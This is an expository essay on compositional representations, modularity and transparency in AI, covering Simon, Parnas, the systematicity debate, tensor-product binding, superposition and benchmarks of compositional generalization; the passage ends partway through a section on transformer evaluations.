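# Compositional representations and the trade-off between modularity and transparency in AI

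## What do compositionality, modularity and transparency mean, and why might they conflict?

Compositionality is the property that the meaning or behaviour of a whole follows from its parts and the way they combine. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where compositionality helps to explain how people understand sentences they have never heard before. AI researchers use it for systems that build complex thoughts, plans or predictions from smaller, reusable parts. Modularity is a related idea from engineering and biology. A modular system consists of parts that each do a limited job and exchange information through a limited interface, meaning the inputs a part accepts and the outputs it returns. Transparency is the degree to which people can find out how a system works and why it gave an output.

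An engineer can divide a system into clear parts and still leave its users unable to explain any of its decisions. Compositionality, modularity and transparency therefore need not occur together, although many researchers reasonably expect them to, because clear parts should make a system easier to inspect.

### The principle of compositionality

In *The Case for Compositionality*, Szabó (2008) gives the standard formulation, in which what a phrase or sentence means is a function of two things: what its parts mean and how they are put together. He adds that philosophers read the principle with a tacit "that's all" clause, so nothing else may contribute to the meaning.

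The word "function" has its mathematical sense here, so the same parts in the same arrangement always yield the same meaning. Swapping a word for an exact synonym therefore cannot change what a sentence means, but rearranging the words can, as in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Most formal languages, such as those of logic, obey the principle. Natural languages fit it less well. Nobody can work out the idiomatic meaning of "kick the bucket" from the meanings of its words, and the meaning of a sarcastic remark depends on more than its words.

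The idea extends beyond sentences. Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, list applications in linguistic, visual and general cognition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to road signs, including one that combines an arrow, the words "1 MILE" and two interstate logos with different numbers. According to the entry, asking whether such signs are compositional requires some idea of what counts as a constituent and how constituents combine. English grammar provides both, but a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers adjusted during training, comes with no grammar, so a formal definition of a compositional interpretation has to supply one.

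Compositionality is attractive in AI because it allows compositional generalization, which means solving a new problem by recombining parts learned from other problems. Salatiello's (2026) survey, *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a network that learns compositionally and can therefore label a white cube correctly even if its training included only white spheres and red cubes.

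### Reusable information and separable machinery

"Modular" is a looser word. Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, found no universally agreed definition and settled for a minimal one: people can break the thing down into sub-entities. They also separate the modularity of a task from the modularity of a model, because dividing an objective into sub-objectives does not by itself divide the network that pursues it. Salatiello asks for more. In his account the elements of a module connect strongly with one another and weakly with elements elsewhere, and typical modules specialise, interact sparsely and work largely on their own. He writes a modular model as

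f(x) = φ(m₁(x), m₂(x), …, m_M(x))

where x is the input, each m is a module and φ combines their outputs. Many such models also have a routing function, which selects the modules that run on a given input. The formula alone demands very little. Any function at all satisfies it if one counts the whole as a single module and lets φ pass the result through unchanged. The requirement of strong links inside and weak links outside does the real work.

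A representation is compositional if its information has reusable parts, and a design is modular if its machinery has separable parts. A system can have either without the other.

A weather service might run a separate program for each city, with each program sending a code from 1 to 500 that stands for a complete forecast. Code 212 might mean morning rain with a cold wind, and 213 might mean fog. An engineer can shut down Lyon's program without affecting Turin's, so the system is modular. But the codes are not compositional, because no part of 212 means "rain" and the codes can't express a forecast that isn't on the list. Something similar happens in real networks. Salatiello describes work by Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, who searched trained networks for the subnetworks behind particular subtasks. They found such subnetworks, but the networks did not reuse them when the same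 rules applied in a different combination.

Suppose a tiny network represents an object's colour and shape as two numbers, c and s. One neuron carries (c + s)/√2 and the other carries (c − s)/√2. Adding the two activities and dividing by √2 recovers the colour, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2 recovers the shape. Any colour can go with any shape, so the representation has reusable parts. But switching off either neuron corrupts both values, because each neuron's activity depends on both colour and shape.

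*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) sorts such cases into a nested hierarchy. Unit-level modularity requires separate functions to occupy separate neurons. Orthogonal modularity requires only that some rotation of the representation space reveals independent subspaces, and linear modularity allows any bounded, invertible linear transformation. The two-neuron network is modular in the orthogonal sense but not at the unit level. The paper tests a proposed division by ablation, disabling a part and seeing which function suffers. Whether the weaker properties should be called modularity is partly a question of terminology, but an engineer who wants to replace the colour part of the two-neuron network still has no separate component to remove.

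Modularity also does not specify the representational unit of knowledge, that is, what the reusable pieces of information should be. *Atomic Units of X* (2026) makes this point after reviewing the modular tradition in software and machine learning.

### Near-decomposability

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gave the classic account of why people can understand large systems. His example is a building perfectly insulated from the outside. Walls that insulate well but imperfectly separate its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, temperatures vary widely across the building. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature has evened out across the building.

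In a matrix of heat flow between cubicles, the entry r_ij is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference. If cubicles in the same room are listed next to each other, the large entries fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and all other entries are either zero or below some small bound ε. Simon calls a system with such a matrix nearly decomposable. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and depends on them only in an aggregate way over long periods. Once temperatures within each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building.

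Simon concedes that very few conceivable systems have this property, although many natural ones do. How many qualify depends on how small ε has to be. Weak links also matter in the long run, since heat leaking slowly through the walls eventually brings every room to the same temperature. Simon defines a complex system as one whose parts interact in a nonsimple way, so that even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction cannot easily infer the properties of the whole.

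### Information hiding

Unlike Simon, who studied systems that people find, David Parnas (1972) considered systems that people build. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, he compared two ways of dividing a small indexing program into modules. The program takes lines of text, forms every circular shift of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order.

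Parnas thought most programmers would follow the flowchart and write one module each for input, shifting, alphabetizing and output, plus a master control module. These modules share tables in memory, so every programmer has to know the format of the tables, down to the packing of four characters into each machine word. In his alternative, a single module stores the lines, and the others access them through a few functions, such as one that returns a given character of a given word in a given line. No other module depends on how the lines are stored, so changing the packing later means editing only that module, rather than every module as in the flowchart design.

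Parnas called the criterion information hiding. Each module hides a design decision, and its designer chooses the interface "to reveal as little as possible about its inner workings". A module is useful because its users don't need to look inside. Parnas also expected the system to be easier to understand, because people could study it one module at a time. But in the flowchart version, understanding the output module requires knowing something about the other three. He called this a subjective judgement.

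His paper makes two further observations that apply to AI. First, both designs could produce the same running program after assembly, though they would differ in the representations people use to change and understand it. A design can therefore be modular without leaving any trace of the modules in what the machine executes. Second, hiding information inside modules would slow the program down, because it would constantly switch between them. He proposed a tool that merges the routines into efficient code, but this could blur the boundaries between modules in the final product.

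A system that is badly divided into modules loses the benefits of modularity. Jackson (2026), in *modularity in software*, describes two ways this can happen. Conflation puts two functions into one module, which makes neither reusable. Fragmentation spreads one function across modules, so changing it means changing more than one module.

Parnas's modules hid their code, but each came with a specification, and a programmer who doubted it could read the code. A neural network used as a module in a modern AI system often comes with little more than a label and some test scores, and a programmer who opens it finds a mass of numbers instead of readable code.

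### What people want when they ask for transparency

An engineer may want to understand one part of a system, perhaps to repair it. A regulator may want to understand the whole system, including whom it refuses and on what grounds. A lawyer handling one disputed case may need only a reliable record of what the parts passed to each other on a certain day.

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand a model's internal workings, in part or in whole. Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can check, from records and tests, what a system did and which part was responsible. A system can easily have one without the other. A sealed device with a complete log of its inputs and outputs may be quite auditable even if nobody understands its mechanism. If a bank publishes a scoring formula that any customer can follow but keeps no record of the figures entered into it, the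 formula is interpretable but its past results are hard to audit.

A readable explanation may be false. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. Suppose a letter tells a rejected applicant that the reason was low income, when the computation depended on their postcode instead. The letter is clear and plausible but unfaithful. An intervention that raises the income and leaves everything else unchanged would expose this, because the decision would stay the same.

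### Three trade-offs in one loan system

A bank might build a loan system from three parts. A reader turns a scanned payslip into text. An extractor returns one number from that text, labelled "monthly income". A decider approves the loan if that number is at least four times the monthly repayment, so a repayment of 500 requires an income of at least 2,000. The bank stores the text, the number and the decision.

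**A module hides its inner workings.** Suppose a payslip shows gross pay of 2,600 and net pay of 1,950. The log records an income of 2,600, and the applicant gets the loan. An auditor can see which figure was passed on, but not why the extractor returned gross pay or whether it will do so again. Some of this hiding is optional. Parnas hid a module's inner workings from the programmers of other modules, but his argument does not require hiding them from an inspector. Even so, a bank may have no right to inspect an extractor it bought from a supplier, or may be unable to understand what it sees when it does.

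**Requiring each part to output only what its label describes can reduce accuracy.** Suppose two loan applicants each earn 2,000 a month. One has a permanent post and will repay; the other has a contract that ends next month and will not. An extractor that reports only income returns 2,000 for both, so the decider must treat them alike and gets one decision wrong. If the bank instead trains the extractor and the decider together, solely to predict repayment, the extractor may learn to return 2,300 for the permanent post and 1,700 for the expiring contract. Both decisions are then correct, but the number labelled "income" is no longer the applicant's income. Researchers call the extra information in that number leakage. Removing it makes the number match its label again, but the decider goes back to getting one decision wrong.

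The bank could avoid the loss in this case by adding a second output labelled "contract type", so the size of the loss depends on how much of the relevant information the designers have named. A similar trade-off arises in robotics. *Going Places* (2025) compares how animals and robots recognise places. It describes modular robot software as transparent and easier to debug, but notes that systems that learn perception, localization and planning jointly may exploit synergies between them and run more efficiently.

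**Parts that are each easy to understand can interact in ways their descriptions leave out.** Suppose now that every part is open and every label is true. To be fair to people near the limit, the bank has the decider request a second payslip whenever the income falls just short, and has the extractor return the higher of the two figures. Both rules are short and defensible. Together, though, they give applicants just below the limit a second chance of a misreading in their favour, while applicants just above it face no second chance of a misreading against them. As a result, the bank lends to too many people, and this effect appears in neither part's description. Errors may also multiply as they pass from the reader to the extractor to the decider.

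Anyone proposing a remedy needs to know which of these problems it addresses. Access to the extractor's inner workings might settle the question of gross and net pay, but it wouldn't help with the second payslip. A test of the whole system is more likely to catch that. A strict rule against leakage would make the figures in the log trustworthy, but the extractor would remain as opaque as before.

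### The case for modules

A single network that runs from the scanned page to the decision avoids misleading labels and awkward interfaces only because it has no intermediate output for people to read. Some people in AI safety therefore argue that several black boxes with known connections are better than one large black box, since people can inspect what passes between them. Sun and Guyon illustrate the practical benefit with a factory that buys raw material, forges parts and assembles them. If the product fails because the material was poor, the managers can fix purchasing and leave forging and assembly alone. But a known connection helps only if people also know what information it carries. They could know exactly how the extractor that returns 2,300 for an income of 2,000 is connected to the rest of the system and still misread its output.

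Simon supports a stronger claim, that modularity may be a condition of understanding anything large. He argued that if important systems exist that are complex but not hierarchic, they may largely escape human observation and understanding, because calculating all their interactions would exceed our memory. He left open whether we understand the world because it is hierarchic, or see it as hierarchic because we miss everything else. But he thought the hierarchy was real to a considerable extent, and he explained why with a parable of two watchmakers. Both build watches of 1,000 parts. One must start again from single parts after every interruption, while the other works with stable subassemblies of about ten parts. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Simon estimates that the first man needs roughly four thousand times as long per watch. Complex things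 that have had time to form will therefore tend to have stable parts.

Salatiello argues for modularity as a design principle: designers should build modules for particular problems instead of one general-purpose block. His first reason is the No Free Lunch theorem, which he takes to imply that no single set of built-in assumptions suits every problem. His second is a result by Poggio and colleagues about functions with a compositional structure, such as a function of eight variables that combines them in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on up a tree. To approximate a function of n variables and smoothness m with error ε, a shallow network needs on the order of ε^(−n/m) units. A deep network whose connections contain the same tree needs on the order of (n − 1)ε^(−2/m). If n = 8, m = 2 and ε = 0.1, and we ignore constant factors, the shallow network needs 10,000 units and the deep network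 needs 70.

Other work from 2026 supports the same conclusion. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports modularity in language models that were not designed to be modular. It argues that a feature found both in brains and in systems shaped by different pressures is probably a general principle of intelligent organization. This argument is somewhat persuasive, but language models learn from human-written text, so the two cases are not fully independent. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) connects modularity directly with transparency by listing opacity among the limitations of monolithic systems and proposing specialised modules, modelled on the cortex, as part of the solution.

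Salatiello's argument is mostly about benefits of modularity other than transparency. His overview of the properties that modular architectures are supposed to promote includes robustness, energy efficiency, compositional generalization and transfer learning, but not transparency. In the evidence he collects on performance, modular networks generalise well to new combinations when their designers know the structure of the task and can assign modules to its subtasks. When the structure is unknown, as in more realistic settings, the modules often fail to specialise and bring no consistent gain.

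Salatiello also considers the view that architectural constraints hold AI systems back. Its best-known statement is Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), which attributes progress in AI to scale rather than handcrafted design. Salatiello replies that scaling is expensive and uses a lot of energy, and that developers have already used nearly all the public text on the internet. This is a reasonable argument about how to spend the next research budget, but it doesn't help the bank decide whether an accurate income figure is worth a few more bad loans.

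## How can a neural network represent reusable parts?

A speaker who understands "the dog bites the cat" also understands "the cat bites the dog". A conventional computer program can easily handle both sentences because it stores the words as separate symbols and can put them in either order. A neural network instead has many simple units joined by connections of different strengths, with no separate symbols for words. Each unit has an activity level, which is a number, so the network represents everything at a given moment as a list of numbers, or vector. If the network has a reusable part for "dog", that part must be some pattern within the list.

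### The systematicity challenge

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used systematicity to argue against connectionism, the view that the mind works like a neural network. Systematicity means that being able to think some thoughts comes with being able to think certain others. In their example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. A tourist with a phrase book may learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but native speakers don't have gaps like that.

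Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, because the two thoughts have the same parts. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and "loves" goes between two noun phrases, anyone who learns this pattern can form four sentences, including "John loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts also consist of parts arranged by a grammar, a view philosophers call the language of thought hypothesis. They expected most animals to be systematic in this way too. It would be strange to find an animal that could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but could never learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square.

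A network could represent "John loves Mary" with one unit each for "John as subject", "loves" and "Mary as object". But "John as subject" and "John as object" would be unrelated units with similar labels, so a network could easily have the first and lack the second. The scheme also fails when someone holds two beliefs at once. "John loves Mary" and "Bill hates Sally" together switch on the same six units as "John loves Sally" and "Bill hates Mary". A designer could add a unit for each role in each complete fact, such as "John as the one who loves Mary", but would then need about as many units as the language has sentences.

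Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that a network could implement a symbolic system, much as transistors do in a computer. But then the symbolic theory would explain the thinking, and the network would explain only the hardware. McLaughlin, in *Systematicity redux*, describes the resulting dilemma. Connectionism is inadequate as a theory of how the mind is organised if it can't explain systematicity, and it offers no alternative to a language of thought if it explains systematicity by implementing one.

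### Replies to the challenge

Some connectionists argue that human thought is less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed. Others point out that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. A programmer could write a grammar in which "dog" may only be a subject and "cat" may only be an object. That system would have reusable symbols but couldn't represent the cat biting the dog. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation therefore also depends on both words belonging to the same category, which is a natural assumption in a symbolic system.

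A different response was to build networks with the required structure. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists models by Pollack, Smolensky, Chalmers and others, and finds it generally unclear whether they meet the challenge. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), Smolensky agreed that networks need to represent structured objects, but he did not want them merely to imitate symbolic programs, which he thought would leave them just as brittle. In his view, a network's vectors can be usefully described in symbols even though the network processes them differently, by satisfying many soft constraints in parallel. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn can reply that this is still a language of thought if the symbolic description explains what the network does. Much of the disagreement is about how accurate that description must be for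 the network to count as an implementation.

The language of thought hypothesis has also changed. In *The Best Game in Town* (2023), Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum describe a language of thought in terms of six properties that tend to occur together: discrete constituents, independence of roles and fillers, predicate–argument structure, logical operators, availability for many kinds of inference, and abstract content. They support the hypothesis with experiments on perception, infants, animals and automatic reasoning in adults, so their case doesn't rest on systematicity alone. They also allow that minds use other formats, such as images. The dog and cat example concerns the independence of roles and fillers, which requires the representation of "dog" to stay the same whether the dog is biting or bitten.

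### Binding a word to its role

Suppose a network represents "dog" as (1, 2) and "cat" as (3, 1). The easiest way to represent both at once is to add the vectors:

dog + cat = (1, 2) + (3, 1) = (4, 3)

Cat plus dog is also (4, 3), so nobody could work out from the total which animal did the biting.

Smolensky's solution is to give each role a vector too, and to bind a word to its role by multiplication. Let the biter's role be (0.6, 0.8) and the bitten animal's role be (0.8, −0.6). The tensor product of a word and a role, written ⊗, is a grid containing every product of a number from the word and a number from the role. With a semicolon between the rows of each grid, the bindings for "the dog bites the cat" are:

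dog ⊗ biter = [0.6, 0.8; 1.2, 1.6]

cat ⊗ bitten = [2.4, −1.8; 0.8, −0.6]

Adding the two grids, position by position, gives the representation of the whole sentence:

[3, −1; 2, 1]

The same procedure gives [2.6, 1.8; 2.2, −0.4] for "the cat bites the dog". The two sentences now have different representations, although they use the same word and role vectors.

To retrieve the biter, the network multiplies each number in a row by the matching number in the biter's role, then adds the products. The first row gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1, and the second gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The result is (1, 2), the vector for "dog". Doing the same with the bitten animal's role gives (3, 1), the vector for "cat".

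The retrieval is exact because the two role vectors are orthogonal (at right angles) and each has length one. Multiplying their matching entries and adding the results gives 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so the cat contributes nothing when the network looks up the biter.

When the roles are not orthogonal, the words interfere. Suppose the biter's role is (1, 0) and the bitten animal's role is (0.6, 0.8). The sentence "the dog bites the cat" becomes [2.8, 2.4; 2.6, 0.8], and looking up the biter now gives (2.8, 2.6). This is the dog's vector plus 0.6 times the cat's. Smolensky showed that the unwanted word always intrudes in the proportion

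cos θ × ‖r_j‖ / ‖r_i‖

where r_i is the role being looked up, r_j is the other role, θ is the angle between them and the bars indicate length. Here both lengths are one and cos θ is 0.6. The consequences can be serious. The point (2.8, 2.6) is about 1.6 from "cat" and 1.9 from "dog", so a network that chose the nearest word would name the wrong animal.

The network can remove the interference by using a different vector for the lookup in place of the biter's role, one that gives 1 when multiplied by the biter's role and 0 when multiplied by the other. In this example that vector is (1, −0.75), and the lookup returns exactly (1, 2). Smolensky proved that such vectors exist whenever the roles are linearly independent, meaning no role is a weighted sum of the others. However, the network has to compute these vectors, and a two-dimensional space allows only two linearly independent roles. Adding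 a third role, such as the place of the bite, requires at least one more role unit.

The number of units also grows quickly. If words take 100 units and roles take 10, the grid needs 1,000. Smolensky's method can represent one sentence inside another by binding the inner sentence to a role in the outer one, but each extra level of nesting multiplies the number of units by 10.

Binding words to roles doesn't solve the problem of two beliefs either. In Smolensky's example, a network stores the letter pairs *ab* and *cd* together, using the roles "first" and "second". It represents *a* and *c* as first and *b* and *d* as second, which is also how it would represent *ad* and *cb*. A more specific role, such as "followed by *b*", separates these cases. But defining each letter's role by its immediate neighbours creates another ambiguity, because the strings *aaa* and *aaaa* then contain the same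 set of bindings.

Tensor products therefore show that a network can represent reusable parts, but nothing forces a trained network to adopt this scheme. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why all minds are systematic, so a connectionist would also have to explain why learning leads to such representations.

### Composition and superposition

Researchers often call a representation "distributed" when it spreads information over many units. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, argues that the term covers two different strategies, composition and superposition. It uses examples that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised in 1989, in which neurons that are either on or off represent coloured shapes.

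Four shapes and four colours make 16 possible objects. A local code has one neuron for each object, such as "red circle", so it needs 16 neurons. A compositional code has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, so it needs eight. Adding a fifth colour requires one more neuron in the compositional code and four more in the local code. With the compositional code, a later part of the network that has learned to respond to "red" can also respond to a red star the first time one appears.

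The disadvantage is that this code doesn't record which color belongs to which shape when the network sees two objects at once. A red circle and a blue square switch on the neurons for red, blue, circle and square, and so do a blue circle and a red square. This is the same problem as with the two beliefs. The local code avoids it because each pair of objects switches on a different pair of neurons.

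The local code also makes it easier for a later neuron to pick out arbitrary groups of objects. Consider a neuron that fires if the sum of its weighted inputs exceeds a threshold. Making it fire for black circles and white triangles, but not for black triangles or white circles, is easy with the local code and impossible with the compositional one. In the compositional code, the weights for black and circle would have to add up to more than the threshold, and so would those for white and triangle, so all four weights would add up to more than twice the threshold. But the weights for black and triangle must not add up to more than the threshold, and neither must those for white and circle, so the same four weights can add up to at most twice the threshold.

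Four on-off neurons have 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns, enough to give every object its own. Olah calls this dense code maximal superposition. Superposition means storing more things than there are neurons by letting their patterns overlap. The dense code uses few neurons, but generally no weighted sum of them can pick out everything red, and the network can't represent two objects at once by adding their patterns.

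Composition and superposition draw on the same limited set of patterns, so using more for one leaves fewer for the other. A set of m on-off neurons has 2^m patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, the network needs a different pattern for each of the 2^n combinations, so n can't be larger than m. Eight neurons can therefore represent either eight features that combine freely or 256 items that never occur together. Retrieving the 256 items requires a nonlinear step, something more than a weighted sum.

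Networks can mix the two strategies because most features are rare and few occur together. Suppose a network has 100 features and at most two are ever present at once. That allows 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 combinations, and 13 on/off neurons have 8,192 patterns. By this count 13 neurons could be enough, whereas the network would need 100 if the features could combine freely. Reading the features out with simple weighted sums would take more than 13. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* to study how unrelated concepts come to share a neuron, and later researchers have developed methods for separating such overlapping features.

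Olah considers composition important for transparency. If a network's state is made of independent features, a person can study the features one at a time, and the number of features grows far more slowly than the number of their combinations. But a complete list of features may still leave out how they are connected. *Relational Composition* (2024) warns that researchers who look only for meaningful vectors may miss the ones that bind features together. In some proposed binding mechanisms, a network attaches the same arbitrary tag to "red" and "circle" to mark that they belong to one object. The tag would mean nothing by itself, so someone inspecting the network might discard it as noise and lose the only record of which colour went with which shape.

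### Measuring compositionality

Few trained networks will be perfectly compositional, so researchers need a measure that comes in degrees. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed tree reconstruction error, or TRE. The method assumes that people already know how to describe each input in terms of parts, for example "blue" and "square". It then looks for the vectors for those parts that come closest to reproducing the network's own representations when combined:

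TRE(X) = (1/n) Σᵢ δ( f(xᵢ), f̂(dᵢ) )

Here X is a set of n inputs, f(xᵢ) is the network's representation of input xᵢ, and dᵢ describes that input in terms of its parts. The function f̂ assigns a vector to each basic part and combines the vectors by a chosen rule, such as addition. The distance between f(xᵢ) and f̂(dᵢ) is δ. The vectors for the parts are chosen to make the total distance as small as possible, and the TRE is the average distance that remains.

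Suppose a network represents a red circle as 1, a red square as 3, a blue circle as 5 and a blue square as 7. The values red = 0, blue = 4, circle = 1 and square = 3 reproduce all four numbers by addition, so the TRE is zero. If the network represents the blue square as 11 instead, no choice of values fits all four objects. The best values leave a total error of 4, an average of 1 per object.

TRE depends heavily on the rule for combining parts. Andreas proves that if every input has its own description and the evaluator may choose any rule, some rule gives a TRE of zero, because it can list the right answer for each combination. An evaluator must therefore commit to a restricted family of rules in advance. A high TRE may then mean that the representation has no parts, or that it combines them in a way the evaluator didn't allow. For example, a tensor product would probably have a high TRE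 if the evaluator allowed only adding word vectors.

A low TRE can mislead too. In one experiment, Andreas trained networks to look at two images that shared a visual concept, such as "digit 8 on a black background", and decide whether a third image belonged with them. TRE was low at the start, rose during training and later fell. He attributes the low starting value to the untrained network encoding little about the differences between inputs. A network that represents everything identically would have a TRE of zero under addition and be useless. Some kinds of representation are also easier to decompose than others, whatever the labels. To account for this, *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) divides the TRE for the real attributes by the TRE for randomly assigned ones. A ratio well below one indicates that the real attributes fit better than arbitrary labels would.

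Language is a harder test, because some phrases are compositional and others are idioms. In *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, Liu and Neubig (2022) applied TRE to 823,000 phrases and four early language models, including BERT and GPT-2. They tried to predict each phrase's vector from the vectors for its two halves. The best rule overall was a weighted sum of the halves plus a constant, usually with more weight on the right half. For one version of BERT, the weights were 12 for the left half and 20 for the right.

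Liu and Neubig then collected human ratings for about 1,000 phrases, matching idioms with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical form and similar frequency. For example, they paired "sail under false colors" with "distribute among poor parishioners". The models' scores mostly didn't match the human ratings. So being able to predict a phrase's vector easily from its parts doesn't show that the phrase's meaning is easy to predict too. These models are old, but the result is a good reason to check any geometric measure against what the phrases mean.

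### Representations and behaviour compared

*Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compares what language models represent with what they answer. It tests a base model, a version trained to follow instructions and a larger model from each of four open model families: LLaMA-2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma2. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and have 2 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

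The first of their three tests, AddOne, checks whether a sentence remains true when an adjective is removed. If a runner set a new record, the runner set a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief. PLANE tests whether an adjective carries over to a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. The third, CompComb, is a set of 45 examples that the researchers wrote themselves. It tests whether a model can identify "trenchcoat" as closer to "coat" than "turncoat" is.

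The models' answers varied widely, and neither larger size nor instruction training reliably improved them:

| Model | AddOne | PLANE | CompComb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 77.97 | 36.70 | 66.67 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, instruction-trained | 18.01 | 33.73 | 72.59 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 78.49 | 35.35 | 45.93 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 77.58 | 33.33 | 77.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, instruction-trained | 20.87 | 34.57 | 73.34 |
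| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 12.62 | 38.14 | 71.11 |

The CompComb column gives the percentage of correct answers. The other two columns give weighted F1, a score out of 100 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

Dhar and colleagues recorded the activity in every fifth layer of each model to examine its representations. For AddOne and PLANE, they trained a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the activities, to predict the right answer. For CompComb, they checked whether the vector for "coat" was closer to "trenchcoat" than to "turncoat". The representations scored above chance in every family, and their scores were much steadier than those for the models' answers. On AddOne and PLANE, the representations usually scored highest in the middle layers. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models encode compositional information but don't consistently use it when they answer.

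This may overstate the difference between knowledge and behaviour, because some of the low scores probably reflect how the models respond to the question format. Five of the twelve models score exactly 33.33 on PLANE, which is what a model would get by always giving the same answer if the two answers were equally common in the test. Three models also share a score of 78.49 on AddOne, which suggests they may be repeating one answer there too. If so, some of the high scores are no better evidence of composition than the low ones.

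The evidence from the representations also has a weakness. The classifiers had thousands of training examples, about 60,000 for PLANE, so they may have learned to combine information that the model itself keeps separate. In Olah's local code, for example, a linear classifier could easily learn to detect "red" by adding up the four neurons for red objects, although the code has no reusable part for red. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't establish a causal link, and suggest changing the internal activity and observing whether the answer changes.

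They also left out the property that Liu and Neubig had measured, which is whether a phrase's vector depends only on the vectors of its immediate parts. They argue that a model may build meanings from the wider context and still be compositional. This is consistent with the general principle, but it makes compositionality harder to rule out. If a model may combine parts in any way and draw on any context, failing to find the parts in its vectors is only weak evidence that it lacks them.

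## Do current models reliably recombine what they know?

A network can have reusable parts in its vectors and still not use them in new combinations. To check, researchers train a network on some combinations and test it on others it hasn't seen. Current models often do well on these tests but fail some completely, and the result often depends on how the researchers chose the combinations to hold back.

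### From SCAN to multi-step problems

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced the best-known test, SCAN, in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). A network has to translate commands into actions, so that "jump twice and walk left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN WALK. Lake and Baroni's recurrent networks got over 99% of commands right when tested on a random sample held back from training. In a harder version, the training data included "jump" only by itself, but included other verbs in many longer commands, such as "walk twice". The best network got about 1% of the longer "jump" commands right, the sort of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity challenge predicts. The networks also failed on most commands that needed more actions than any in training.

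Five years later, Lake and Baroni reported a network that did far better after training they call meta-learning for compositionality. The network trains on a long series of miniature languages, each with a few translated examples and some new phrases to translate. The same word means different things in different languages, so memorising meanings doesn't help. They compared the network with people on an invented language whose words stood for coloured circles. Both gave the expected answer about four times in five, and they made similar mistakes. The network also passed the "jump" test. But it failed when answers were longer than those in training or sentences had unfamiliar structures, so it had learned only the kinds of recombination it had practised. In *Compositional-ARC* (2026), Mondorf and colleagues extended the method to grid puzzles, where a network with 5.7 million parameters beat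 several far larger language models.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri and colleagues, 2023) examined multi-step problems, such as multiplication and logic puzzles. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell quickly as the numbers grew. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were often matching pieces of a calculation to pieces they had seen in training, without carrying out the whole procedure. Later models do better partly because they write down intermediate results, and voting on each small step has since let models complete far longer sequences.

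### Scale and coverage

Larger models trained on more data may recombine parts without any special method. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found that ordinary networks get better at this as data and model size grow, provided the training examples cover the space of tasks well enough. When a network succeeded, a weighted sum of its internal activity was enough to recover the parts of the task. Redhardt and colleagues report that how well the parts can be recovered this way also correlates with image generators' failures to combine concepts they have learned.

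For vision, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis et al., 2025) varied the amount of data separately from the number of concepts and the share of their combinations it covered. Generalization improved with more diverse data, but not with more data alone. With wider coverage, the networks learned to represent a red square as the sum of a vector for "red" and a vector for "square". Such a representation needs very few examples: with ten colours and ten shapes, 19 well-chosen combinations out of 100 determine the rest, because there are only 20 vectors to find and one can be chosen arbitrarily. The paper also tested two widely used vision models, DINO and CLIP, which scored above chance but well short of perfect.

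The two papers' findings are more compatible than their titles suggest. Extra data helps if it adds new combinations, but a million more pictures of red circles would not add any.

### Unseen combinations that aren't new

A test can easily overstate how well a network recombines what it knows. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to apply a sequence of simple functions to a six-letter string. "Direct" models learned only from the final answers, while "step-by-step" models also learned from the result after each function. The tests combined functions from training into sequences the models had not seen.

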